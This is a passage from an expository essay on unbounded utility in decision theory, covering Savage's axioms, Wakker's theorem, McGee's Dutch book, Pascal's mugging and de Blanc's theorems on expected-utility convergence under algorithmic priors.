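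- Symmetric Unbounded Utilities: there are an outcome Z and an endless list of outcomes Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, …, alternately better and worse than Z, such that Y₁ ≻ Z, Z ≻ ⅔Y₁ + ⅓Y₂, ⅔Y₂ + ⅓Y₃ ≻ Z, Z ≻ ⅔Y₃ + ⅓Y₄, and so on. Each new outcome is extreme enough to outweigh the previous one at half its probability.
- Weak Dominance: if every part of a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is better than that outcome. If every part is worse, the mixture is worse.

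Utilities of 0 for Z and 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on for the others would meet the first of these conditions. We now divide one gamble into parts in two different ways:

1. Let H be the gamble ½Y₁ + ¼Y₂ + ⅛Y₃ + (1/16)Y₄ + (1/32)Y₅ + ….
2. Pair the outcomes from the beginning, so that H = ¾(⅔Y₁ + ⅓Y₂) + (3/16)(⅔Y₃ + ⅓Y₄) + …. The weights 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on add up to 1.
3. Every bracket is worse than Z, so by Weak Dominance Z ≻ H.
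4. Now leave Y₁ by itself and pair the rest, so that H = ½Y₁ + ⅜(⅔Y₂ + ⅓Y₃) + (3/32)(⅔Y₄ + ⅓Y₅) + …. These weights also add up to 1.
5. Y₁ and every bracket are better than Z, so by Weak Dominance H ≻ Z. This contradicts step 3 by Antisymmetry.

A similar argument works with exact ties. If the outcomes have utilities of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, each bracket is exactly as good as Z. If mixing gambles that are all as good as Z always gives a gamble as good as Z, the pairing in step 2 implies that H is as good as Z. Under the pairing in step 4, H is an even chance of Y₁ or something as good as Z, so H should be better than Z, because Y₁ is. The first pairing corresponds to taking the sum ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + … to be 0, and the second to taking it to be ½.

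### What it costs to reject a premise

Hardly anyone would give up Antisymmetry, because preferring both A to B and B to A gives an agent no guidance in choosing between them.

The easiest solution is to deny that utilities are unbounded. Savage's axioms already imply that they are bounded, and each part of the symmetric list would then eventually run out of sufficiently extreme outcomes. But bounded utility has odd consequences for people who care about the distant future. Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee, who himself devised a betting argument for bounded utility, on someone who must be willing to give up a thousand years of happiness, starting at some remote date, for a Snickers bar today. This example assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever happens later. Arntzenius and colleagues avoid that assumption with the example of Methuselah. For any chance p above zero, he prefers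 a chance p of some sufficiently large number of extra years to $1 for certain. His preferences look coherent, but they require unbounded utility.

Many people would say that they have such preferences, and that a proof cannot make them care less about long lives or large populations. They could accept a limit in only one direction, for instance by holding that things can get arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. The proof that needs the symmetric list then fails, because the list doesn't exist. But the other proof still works in reverse, with each outcome more than twice as bad as the one before.

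Russell and Isaacs show that the countable principle does not quite require bounded utility in the ordinary sense. They restate it for gambles as Countable Independence, which extends the Independence axiom to infinite mixtures. Countable Independence rules out any endless list of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the previous one, relative to a fixed baseline, but it permits some infinite differences in value. In their example, Maggie can give a visit to the aquarium lexical priority over one to the park, because the list of ever better things ends at the aquarium.

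Complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when lexical lists of bounded utilities represent them. The lists may be infinitely long, so an agent may give today's happiness strict priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on for ever. But she may not give each day strict priority over the one before, because there would then be no most important day. Russell and Isaacs admit that they would not have arrived at this structure by intuition. They also find preferences like Methuselah's reasonable, and are not sure which side to take.

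Someone who keeps unbounded utilities can instead reject Dominance. She might treat all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good, or refuse to compare them. Either policy avoids G ≻ G, but leaves her with no preference between a St. Petersburg ticket and a ticket that pays one unit more in every state. She could restore that preference by adding statewise dominance while still rejecting the stronger principle about mixtures. A defender of unbounded utility can give up Dominance more easily than Weak Dominance. Rejecting Weak Dominance would leave her with a gamble that is not better than a holiday even though every part of it is.

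Ignoring very small probabilities also violates Dominance, even in finite mixtures. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a thousand and, for each of ten different enormous prizes, prefers a one-in-500 chance of winning it to a sure dollar. If she draws one of those ten gambles at random, her chance of each prize is only one in 5,000. She therefore ignores every prize and prefers the sure dollar to the mixture, even though she prefers each gamble in it to the dollar.

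Another response is to reject the assumption that the agent must rank every infinite gamble. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the set of gambles she ranks to include all their finite mixtures, but not their infinite mixtures. Suppose she ranks only gambles whose expected absolute utility is finite, such as a gamble that pays utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive integer n, which has an expected utility of 2. Finite mixtures of these gambles also meet this condition, as do the gambles that result from conditioning on an event with positive probability. She can rank all of them by expected utility even if her utilities have no upper bound. The proofs don't apply to her, because she doesn't rank G and H.

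This response fits expected utility theory well, but it requires her to be lucky or disciplined in what she believes. If she gives even a tiny positive probability to facing G, her overall prospects have infinite expected utility and fall outside the permitted set. She also has no preferences about G, which goes further than considering it improbable. A stricter version allows only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. But a parent deciding how to bring up a child affects how the child will act in every situation the child might face, and it is hard to see why there should be only finitely many of these.

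We could also question the assumption that gambles are equally good if they give the same probabilities of the same payoffs. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that coherent preferences over St. Petersburg gambles can require an agent to reject this assumption. Let X be the payoff of a St. Petersburg ticket, and suppose a separate fair coin is tossed. One new ticket pays 2X on heads and 2 on tails, and another pays 2 on heads and 2X on tails. Each has the same chances as X: a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, and so on. But together they always pay 2X + 2, which is 2 more than two tickets that each pay X. If swapping a ticket for one with the same chances were always worth nothing, swapping both X tickets for the new ones would be worth nothing, even though it guarantees a gain of 2.

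Rejecting the assumption blocks the proof about G, because G′ can then be a better gamble than G even though it has the same probabilities. But an agent who rejects it can no longer judge a ticket by its prizes and their chances. Lin's preferences also still conflict with the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because she prefers B given every result for A and A given every result for B, whether or not she considers the tickets equally good beforehand.

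## Whether the axioms of rational choice require bounded utility

Unbounded utility causes so many problems with infinite gambles that many theorists want to rule it out, and some claim that the axioms of rational choice already do. Whether they are right depends largely on which gambles the agent has to rank.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

If the four axioms apply only to simple gambles, they permit unbounded utility. An agent could then rank every simple gamble by the expectation of an unbounded function and all other gambles in some unrelated way.

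*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, an essay on LessWrong, presents as orthodox the view that bounded utility follows from Savage's axioms or from the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. Continuity implies bounded utility only if the agent also ranks all infinite gambles by the same four axioms and respects statewise dominance. The axioms then give every gamble a finite value, but if utility is unbounded, dominance makes the St. Petersburg gamble worth more than any finite amount, as it was for Russell and Isaacs's character Lin. Without dominance, the agent could give the St. Petersburg gamble any finite value, as Terrence Fine showed, so the argument fails.

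### Savage's seven axioms

Savage did not take probabilities as given. His agent chooses between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one outcome in the states where it rains and another in the states where it stays dry. An event is a set of states. In plain words, the axioms are:

- P1: the agent's preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
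- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes in the same way for both acts does not affect the preference between them.
- P3: if one outcome is better than another, it is also better given any event that the agent does not treat as impossible.
- P4: which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: she is not indifferent between all outcomes.
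- P6: if she prefers f to g, then for any outcome x she can divide the states into finitely many events, so small that changing either act to yield x throughout any one of them leaves her preference as it was.
- P7: if, given some event, f is at least as good as every outcome that g could yield there, then f is at least as good as g given that event. The same holds with "at most as good" in both places.

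P2 lets us define preference "given an event". An agent prefers one act to another given an event if they prefer the first after we alter the two acts outside the event so that they agree there.

The first six axioms give a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. Roughly, P4 reveals which events the agent considers more probable, and P6 lets us measure how much more probable by dividing the states ever more finely. The agent then ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. The six axioms allow unbounded utility if we consider only such acts.

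Baccelli and Hartmann note that P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It seems as harmless as the other axioms. If a holiday is at least as good as every prize in a lottery, a ticket should not be better than the holiday. The first six axioms already guarantee this for lotteries with finitely many prizes, and P7 extends the guarantee to lotteries with infinitely many. With P7 added, expected utility ranks all acts.

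### How P7 forces utility to be bounded

Suppose that utility has no upper limit. Let z be an outcome with utility 0 and y an outcome with utility 1. A contradiction follows in six steps:

1. P6 lets us divide the states as finely as repeated coin tosses would, so there are separate events A₁, A₂, A₃, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let f be the act that yields z on A₁ and, for each later n, an outcome with utility of at least 2ⁿ on Aₙ. Any states left over have probability 0, and there f yields z.
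2. Let fₙ be the same act with z in place of every outcome after Aₙ. It has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least n − 1. Everything that f could yield after Aₙ is at least as good as z, so by P7, f is at least as good as fₙ.
3. Every outcome has some finite utility, and n − 1 exceeds that utility when n is large enough. The act f is therefore better than every outcome.
4. Let g be the same as f, except that it yields y instead of z on A₁. By the same reasoning, g is better than every outcome.
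5. Since f is better than every outcome that g could yield, P7 makes f at least as good as g.
6. But f and g differ only on A₁, which has probability 1/2, and there g yields the better outcome. By P2 and P3, g is better than f, which contradicts step 5.

If utility has no lower limit, the other half of P7 leads to a similar contradiction.

Lin, for example, values a St. Petersburg ticket above every sum that another such ticket could pay. P7 therefore implies that her ticket is exactly as good as the same ticket with $50 added, but P2 and P3 imply that the extra $50 makes it better.

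Savage did not foresee that his axioms require bounded utility. In 1954 he proved that they give expected utility for acts whose utilities stay within fixed limits, and he left all other acts as an open problem. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits Peter Fishburn and Savage himself with discovering that the axioms rule out such acts. Fishburn published the result in 1970, and Savage added a footnote about it to his second edition in 1972. Kenneth Arrow found that a similar set of axioms has the same consequence.

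The history weakens the argument for bounded utility a little. Nobody adopted Savage's axioms in order to bound utility, so anyone who finds the bound implausible can treat it as evidence that one of the assumptions was too strong. P7 is the obvious candidate, but the proof also needs P2, infinitely many events of positive probability, and an agent who has preferences about f and g. Savage guaranteed the last of these by requiring the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including ones that nobody could bring about, such as an act that yields a dry walk without an umbrella in exactly the states where it pours.

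### Wakker's theorem for unbounded utility

Wakker blames this last requirement. He agrees with Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler that completeness over a large range of options is the most questionable condition in decision theory. In his version of Savage's theorem, the agent must rank all acts with finitely many outcomes, but she need not rank every other act. If she does rank some other act, she must also rank certain capped versions of it. We cap an act at an outcome m by replacing everything better than m with m. Two new conditions then govern the acts with infinitely many outcomes:

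- Step equivalence: every act that she ranks is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes.
- Truncation-continuity: if she prefers f to an act g with finitely many outcomes, then some capped version of f is still at least as good as g. The mirror image holds for acts worse than g, with a floor in place of the cap.

Together with slightly adjusted versions of Savage's axioms, these conditions imply that she maximises expected utility and that every act she ranks has a finite expected utility, while allowing her utility function to be unbounded.

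The earlier gamble, which yields utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ, has an expected utility of 2. Capped at 5 it is worth 1.94, and capped at 10 it is worth 1.998. If the agent prefers the gamble to a sure thing worth 1.99, she also prefers the version capped at 10. Truncation-continuity requires the capped versions to account for all of an act's value, so she cannot value this gamble at 3, say, when every capped version is worth less than 2.

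The St. Petersburg gamble fails step equivalence because it is better than every act with finitely many outcomes. The agent can't avoid this by declaring the gamble equal to something worth 10, because Wakker's counterpart of P7 requires the gamble to be at least as good as its capped versions, and the version capped at 2¹⁰ is worth 11.

The Pasadena game, with its alternating gains and losses, violates the other condition, truncation-continuity. A cap at any level limits the gains but leaves an infinite expected loss, so every capped version is worse than every act with finitely many outcomes. Suppose the agent nevertheless considers the uncapped game exactly as good as some sure thing. She then prefers the game to any worse sure thing, so truncation-continuity requires some capped version to be at least as good as that worse sure thing. But no capped version is, because a sure thing has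 only one outcome.

The theorem therefore sorts infinite gambles by conditions on preference, without referring to utility in advance. It also allows common models that Savage's axioms exclude, such as a normal distribution of utilities, which has no highest or lowest value. Wakker stresses that he gives up only one of Savage's postulates, completeness over all acts. He rewrites P7 because Savage's wording becomes too weak when fewer acts are available, but the two versions are equivalent in Savage's setting. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* had relaxed completeness for the same purpose in 1986, but in Wakker's view it left several problems open, including how to handle utility that is unbounded both above and below.

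This is strong evidence that Savage's principles of consistency do not by themselves require bounded utility. However, the theorem does not help someone choose between two St. Petersburg tickets. Wakker leaves such choices to future research and suggests that something like the overtaking criterion for endless streams may suit them.

### The dispute over infinite gambles

In a LessWrong debate about unbounded utility functions, Sniffnoy argues that we can't have both unbounded utility and an expected utility formula that covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes. A utility function is meant to describe preferences, and the axioms guarantee that it does for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Other gambles require a further guarantee, and the axiom that supplies it in Savage's system also makes utility bounded. Someone who calculates the expectation of an unbounded function over an infinite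 gamble is therefore relying on a formula that no axiom supports. On this view, the St. Petersburg paradox arises only because people insist on using unbounded utility and the formula together.

Richard Kennaway replied in *Utility need not be bounded* that the flaw lies in Savage's treatment of infinity. He compared the problem to defining the area under a curve. Over the whole real line, some functions have a finite integral, some have an infinite one, and some, such as the sine function, have none because the area keeps rising and falling as the interval grows. Mathematicians began with simple functions whose areas are obvious, extended the definition by taking limits, and accepted that some functions have no integral, rather than declaring that the real numbers must be bounded.

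Kennaway revises Savage's axioms in a similar way. He begins with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adds other acts as limits of these. Every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, with the same probabilities and utilities, but Kennaway's also allow unbounded utility. He admits the St. Petersburg gamble, assigning it infinite utility, and excludes games like the Pasadena game from the start. He published the revised axioms online rather than in a journal, so they have had less scrutiny than Wakker's.

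The two revisions differ over the St. Petersburg gamble. Wakker excludes it and keeps the sure-thing principle. Kennaway includes it, but gives the same infinite utility to the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more in every state, and accepts that neither is preferable. He recognises that the sure-thing principle must fail for such games and calls the intuition that Petrograd is better untrustworthy. This is a serious drawback, since the intuition rests only on the idea that more is better. Excluding the gamble, as Wakker does, looks preferable for anyone who wants to keep Savage's reasoning.

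Kennaway also argues that nobody could offer the St. Petersburg gamble, because it would take unlimited resources to cover every possible prize. This argument does not justify a restriction on which acts exist because, as he concedes, it applies equally to a game whose prizes grow by one unit per toss, which has finite expected utility and which his axioms allow.

The analogy with integration also has a weak point. We can safely leave a function without an integral, but an agent who faces an act without a value will still do something, even if it is only to walk away. The analogy does show that a theory can be rigorous without covering every case.

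Sniffnoy's argument shows that no unbounded utility function can rank all infinite gambles by expected utility. But it does not establish that utility must be bounded, because it treats infinite gambles as a single class. Wakker's theorem guarantees that preferences follow expected utility for infinite gambles whose expected utility is finite, even if utility is unbounded.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms

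The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that avoids Savage's problem in another way. Their agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can't construct new gambles by attaching any outcome she likes to any state. As Kennaway explains, the available gambles are part of the world as she believes it to be.

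Under these axioms every proposition has a finite value, but the values may have no upper or lower limit. Suppose an agent assigns value n to a fair coin first landing heads on toss n. The proposition that the first heads comes after toss k then has value k + 2, which is finite for every k but grows without limit.

If getting the first head on toss n were worth 2ⁿ, "the first head comes after the first toss" would have infinite value, and so would "the first head comes on the first toss or later". The averaging axiom says that if one proposition is better than another incompatible with it, their disjunction must fall strictly between them. Adding the possibility of heads on the first toss, which is worth only 2, should therefore make the proposition worse, but its value would still be infinite. So an agent who satisfies the axioms cannot combine these probabilities with these values.

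In this theory, preferences do not always settle whether utility is bounded. For example, the agent for whom the first heads on toss n has utility n and probability 1/2ⁿ is described equally well if we give that outcome utility 4n/(n + 2) and probability (n + 2)/4 × 1/2ⁿ. The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the new utilities never reach 4. A proposition's value changes from V to 4V/(V + 2), which increases with V, so the ranking of propositions stays the same. Her preferences between propositions about the coin therefore fit both an unbounded and a bounded utility function. This conversion is impossible when utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because some of the new probabilities would be negative. In Savage's theory the question can't arise, because choices between acts fix the agent's probabilities uniquely.

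### A Dutch book against unbounded utility

Vann McGee also defended bounded utility in 1999, without relying on Savage's axioms. He argued that an agent with unbounded utility is vulnerable to a Dutch book even if her probabilities satisfy the probability axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee her a loss.

We can build a simple book of this kind from the coin that is tossed until it lands heads. Bet 1 loses 1 unit of utility if the first heads comes on toss 1 and wins 3 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 2 loses 4 on toss 2 and wins 9 on toss 3. The later bets continue the pattern:

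| First heads | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |

Each win is one more than twice the loss in the same bet and half as likely as that loss, so every bet has a positive expected utility. Bet 1 is worth 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, bet 2 is worth 9/8 − 4/4 = 1/8, and each later bet is worth half as much as the one before. But each loss after the first is one more than the previous bet's win. If the agent takes all the bets, she loses exactly 1 unit no matter when the first heads comes up.

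The book needs unbounded utility because the stakes must more than double from one bet to the next. If utility is bounded, a win late in the sequence can't be large enough to make up for the loss before it, which is twice as probable. More generally, if utility is bounded and only finitely many of the bets matter in any one state, then as the agent adds bets, her expected utility approaches that of taking them all. A series of improvements therefore cannot end in a certain loss.

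That protection depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of separate events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Savage's axioms guarantee this only for finite lists, so they allow an event A with probability 1/2 that consists of infinitely many separate parts, each with probability 0. Suppose that for each n the agent accepts 1/2ⁿ⁺² units in return for losing 1 unit if the nth part of A occurs. Each bet has positive expected utility. From all of them together, she receives 1/4 of a unit and loses 1 if A occurs. If she also takes an even bet of half a unit on A, she loses 1/4 whatever happens, although no stake is larger than 1.

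The same gap allows an act to tie with one that dominates it. Suppose one act yields a fixed outcome throughout A, and another yields an outcome better by 1/n of a unit on the nth part of A. The second act is better in every state of A. But its gain exceeds any given positive amount on only finitely many parts, which have a total probability of 0, so the expected gain is zero and the acts tie. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that such ties usually arise under Savage's axioms. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) connects them with his requirement that preferences cover every act and that every event have a probability. Advocates of bounded utility who appeal to Savage for protection against sure losses must therefore also assume countable additivity.

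Arntzenius and colleagues reject McGee's argument on the more general ground that Dutch book arguments fail when infinitely many decisions are involved. With infinitely many options, as with the days for drinking the wine, each may be worse than some other. Here, taking the first bet is better than taking none, taking the first two is better still, and so on without end, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. If the agent chooses a whole set of bets at once, she need not take them all, just as Eve need not take every piece of the apple. She can choose only the first ten, which are worth 0.4995 together. No finite set of the bets is worth more than 0.5, and she can come as close to that as she likes even though her utility is unbounded.

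The reply is less convincing if the bets arrive one at a time and she can't commit herself to stopping. Each new bet is then worth taking, but taking them all guarantees a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues again blame her inability to bind herself. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* likewise compares an agent with unbounded utility to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if he expects her to pay him afterwards. The traveller would do well to commit herself to paying.

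But Russell and Isaacs's point about Lin also applies here. The agent could have refused every bet, and no set of bets is better than refusing in every state, because any set she takes loses on the toss where its first bet loses. Refusing guaranteed no loss, so the absence of a best option does not fully excuse her. Eve, however, can have bounded utility, since the apple is finite and expulsion need only be finitely bad, and a series of individually sensible choices still ruins her. Bounding utility would therefore protect an agent from McGee's bets but not from every trap of this kind.

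## When an agent's beliefs make expected utility infinite

Under Wakker's axioms, an agent can have unbounded utility as long as every option she ranks has a finite expected utility. Whether her options meet this condition depends on her beliefs. Their expected utilities stay finite if she considers large utilities unlikely enough, but some ordinary beliefs, and a well-known formal rule for learning from evidence, give large utilities too much probability.

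### How unlikely large utilities must be

If utility is never negative, expected utility is

E[U] = ∫₀^∞ P(U > t) dt.

To calculate expected utility this way, we plot the chance that utility exceeds t against t and measure the area under the curve. A 0.1 chance of a prize with utility 5, for example, gives a strip 5 long and 0.1 high, with an area of 0.5. Expected utility is finite if the curve falls fast enough to keep the total area finite. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from this formula to extend expected utility to artificial agents whose beliefs are not ordinary probabilities.

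| Gamble | Chance that utility exceeds t, for t ≥ 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ | 1/2ᵏ when t lies between k and k + 1 | 2 |
| Utility 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ (St. Petersburg) | Between 1/t and 2/t | Infinite |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 1/t² | 2 |
| Power law with exponent 1.1 | 1/t^1.1 | 11 |
| Power law with exponent 1 | 1/t | Infinite |

In the St. Petersburg gamble, the strip under the curve from t = 2ᵏ to t = 2ᵏ⁺¹ is twice as wide and half as high as the one before it, so every strip has area 1. For a power law with exponent a and minimum utility 1, the total area is a/(a − 1) if a > 1 and infinite otherwise.

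A gamble can fail this test even though every outcome has finite utility. Such distributions have no upper limit, but Ord points out that this does not make them unrealistic, since most widely used distributions have none either. However, the averages of distributions that fail the test are very sensitive to extreme values. If we cap utility at 10¹⁰⁰, the power law with exponent 1 has an expected utility of only about 231. With exponent 0.5, the same cap gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the expected utility depends almost entirely on where we set the cap.

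The test applies to utility, not money. Suppose the chance that a venture pays more than t dollars is 1/t^0.8. The average payout is infinite, but if an agent's utility is the square root of money, her chance of getting a utility above t is 1/t^1.6, and her expected utility is about 2.67. If utility can also be negative, gains and losses need separate tests, and the Pasadena game fails both tests.

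### Not knowing the risk of death

The tail test shows how uncertainty about a constant risk of death can make an agent's expected lifespan infinite, as Ord observed. If the risk is h per year, her chance of living more than t years is e^(−ht), and the area under this curve is 1/h. If she considers every h between 0 and K equally likely, the chance becomes

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

which is close to 1/(Kt) when t is large. This is a power law with exponent 1, so the area is infinite. With K equal to 1%, she has about a 10% chance of living more than 1,000 years and about a 0.01% chance of living more than a million.

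These chances shrink slowly because survival is evidence of safety. An agent who has survived 10,000 years will have lowered her estimate of her annual risk to about one in 10,000. Ord notes that uncertainty about the risk works like a discount rate that declines over time towards the lowest risk she considers possible, which here is zero.

If her utility is proportional to her lifespan, she can't use expected utility to decide whether to take a medicine that would halve her risk of death. The medicine doubles her expected lifespan for every possible h, but her overall expected utility is infinite with or without it.

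Small changes to her beliefs or her utility function make her expected utility finite. If she is certain that h is at least one in a trillion, her expected lifespan is about 2,300 years. If her probability density for h is proportional to h, it is 200 years. If she keeps her original beliefs but her utility is the square root of her lifespan, her expected utility is about 17.7, the same as for a certain life of 314 years. Hardly anyone could say whether her original beliefs about h or one of these alternatives is right, although the choice determines whether she can use expected utility to make decisions.

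### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* describes a more extreme case. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

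Suppose the victim uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number adds little to the length. Even if the whole story takes a million bits, its probability is about 1 in 10^301,030. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives an enormous number of expected deaths, so if her utility is proportional to the number of lives, she should apparently pay, even though the threat is absurdly improbable.

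Some commenters on the essay replied that refusing is as likely to save the people as to kill them, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost exactly, and another commenter pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A different objection is that a mugger whose claims can't be checked has a strong incentive to exaggerate, so the number he names gives the victim no information. This is a good reason to doubt him, but it doesn't obviously make his threat less likely in proportion to that number.

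Everything in the mugging is finite, so if it were the only hypothesis of its kind, expected utility would still give an answer, though an unwelcome one. But Solomonoff induction gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, including infinitely many with even larger stakes, and the agent must take these into account even if it never meets a mugger.

### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that these hypotheses leave an agent without a finite expected utility. His assumptions are:

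- The environment is an unknown function that turns one whole number into another. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output. So far it has tested finitely many inputs.
- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its results so far. A function is computable if some program always returns its value.
- On a numbered list of all programs, some computable rule assigns each number a positive lower bound. Whenever that program expresses one of the agent's hypotheses, the hypothesis is at least that probable. The agent's probabilities need not be computable themselves.
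- Utility is unbounded, and some unbounded computable function never exceeds it in absolute value.

The proof uses a function B that grows faster than any program can keep up with. For an untested input k, let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on k, ignoring programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function F were greater than B everywhere. We could then write a program that finds its own number x on the list, computes F(x) and outputs it. B(x) would have to be at least F(x), which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The rest of the proof has four steps:

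1. Take any program that gives an output on k, and call the output m. Build a hypothesis that agrees with every result so far but, on untested inputs, returns a number whose utility is at least m in absolute value. The agent must give this hypothesis a positive probability.
2. A program can carry out this construction, so the lower bound on the new hypothesis's probability is also computable. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1 divided by this bound among the first x programs, rounded up.
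3. B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. In each such case, one of the first x programs gives a hypothesis with a utility of at least B(x) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(x).
4. Multiplying the two gives at least 1. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

The sum is infinite if utility is never negative, and may be undefined if utility can take both signs. De Blanc concludes that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge under these beliefs exactly when the function is bounded.

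The assumed lower bound depends only on a program's number, so it can't reflect how large the program's output will be. In general, the only way to find out the size is to run the program, which may never stop. Solomonoff induction satisfies the assumption because it weights programs by their length.

An agent in this model could return to an input it has already tested, since it knows the utility of the result. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) removes this option by having the agent and the environment take turns forever. In each cycle the agent acts and receives a perception, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound. Its utility must be "computably unbounded from above", meaning that a program can compute lower bounds on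 utility from certain finite beginnings of a sequence, and these bounds can be arbitrarily high.

The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or +∞, no matter how much the agent has observed. If the agent's utility is computably unbounded from below, expected utility is either undefined or −∞. If it is computably unbounded in both directions, both results apply, so expected utility is undefined.

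The environments in this proof replay everything the agent has seen and then deliver a very good sequence of perceptions whatever it does, so their contributions might cancel when the agent compares two policies. But the agent also considers environments that deliver the good sequence only if it takes one particular action next. Applying the proof to these shows that, if two policies recommend different actions now, the difference between their expected utilities contains infinitely many large terms in favour of each.

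### A computable St. Petersburg game

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of artificial agents, suggested a shorter argument. Suppose the agent has a computable utility function with no upper limit, and consider a program that does the following:

1. It simulates tosses of a fair coin until heads comes up. If this happens on toss n, it sets a target of 2ⁿ.
2. It goes through a list of outcomes until it finds one whose utility is at least the target.
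3. It produces that outcome.

The search always ends, because utility is computable and unbounded. The program is a St. Petersburg gamble, so its expected utility is infinite. Solomonoff's universal prior is a mixture of all probabilistic programs, so it gives this one positive weight. Even if that weight is 1/2^1,000, this program alone adds an infinite amount to expected utility.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished set of notes, gives a similar argument without random tosses. For each m, there is a possible universe whose program contains a record of everything the agent has observed and then runs a long, happy life f(m) times, where f(m) = m↑↑↑m. The program needs a fixed number of bits, C, plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its probability is roughly 1/(2^C × m). The probabilities must shrink slightly faster than this, or they would add up to more than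 1, but f(m) grows so quickly that the correction makes no difference. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the sum of probability times utility diverges.

The argument also shows why experience doesn't make expected utility finite. Including the agent's past observations makes C larger, which lowers all these probabilities by the same finite factor, so the infinite sum stays infinite.

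### Making high stakes improbable

One response is a leverage penalty, which divides the probability of a hypothesis by N, the number of people whose fate the agent would control if the hypothesis were true. The idea is that few people in a large population can decide what happens to everyone else, so the agent should doubt that she is one of them. When utility is proportional to N, the N in the utility cancels the N in the penalty. Each hypothesis then adds no more to expected utility than its probability before the penalty, and those probabilities add up to at most 1, so expected utility stays finite.

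*Pascal's Muggle*, a later essay, raises the concern that such a penalty makes an agent unresponsive to evidence. A stranger offers to save 10^(10¹⁰⁰) lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. An agent who initially gave his claim a probability below 1 in 10^(10¹⁰⁰) should apparently still disbelieve him. To reach even odds, she would need evidence as strong as correctly predicting about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ coin tosses.

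However, her choices are more reasonable than her beliefs. If the penalty exactly cancels the stakes, evidence that makes the offer a billion times more likely to be genuine also multiplies its expected value by a billion. With enough evidence, she would pay the five dollars while still almost certain that the stranger was lying. A steeper penalty would remove even this sensitivity to evidence.

Paul Christiano, who set out the impossibility proofs about infinite mixtures described earlier, objects that the penalty addresses the wrong quantity. If a universe can contain one person whose decision affects 3↑↑↑3 people, another can contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who reason alike and so tend to choose alike. When one of them decides to eat a sandwich, they all do, and the total effect is just as large. A leverage penalty doesn't apply because none of them holds an unusual position.

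Someone who counts only the effects her own decision causes can resist the point about sandwiches. But the penalty still doesn't give her a finite expected utility if she cares about everyone in the universe, because it doesn't apply to hypotheses on which she is an ordinary member of a vast, happy population, or to de Blanc's environments that reward the agent whatever it does. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* also argues that if beings who never make decisions matter morally, one agent could control the fate of N of them without having gained that position over any other decision-maker, which removes the original reason for the penalty.

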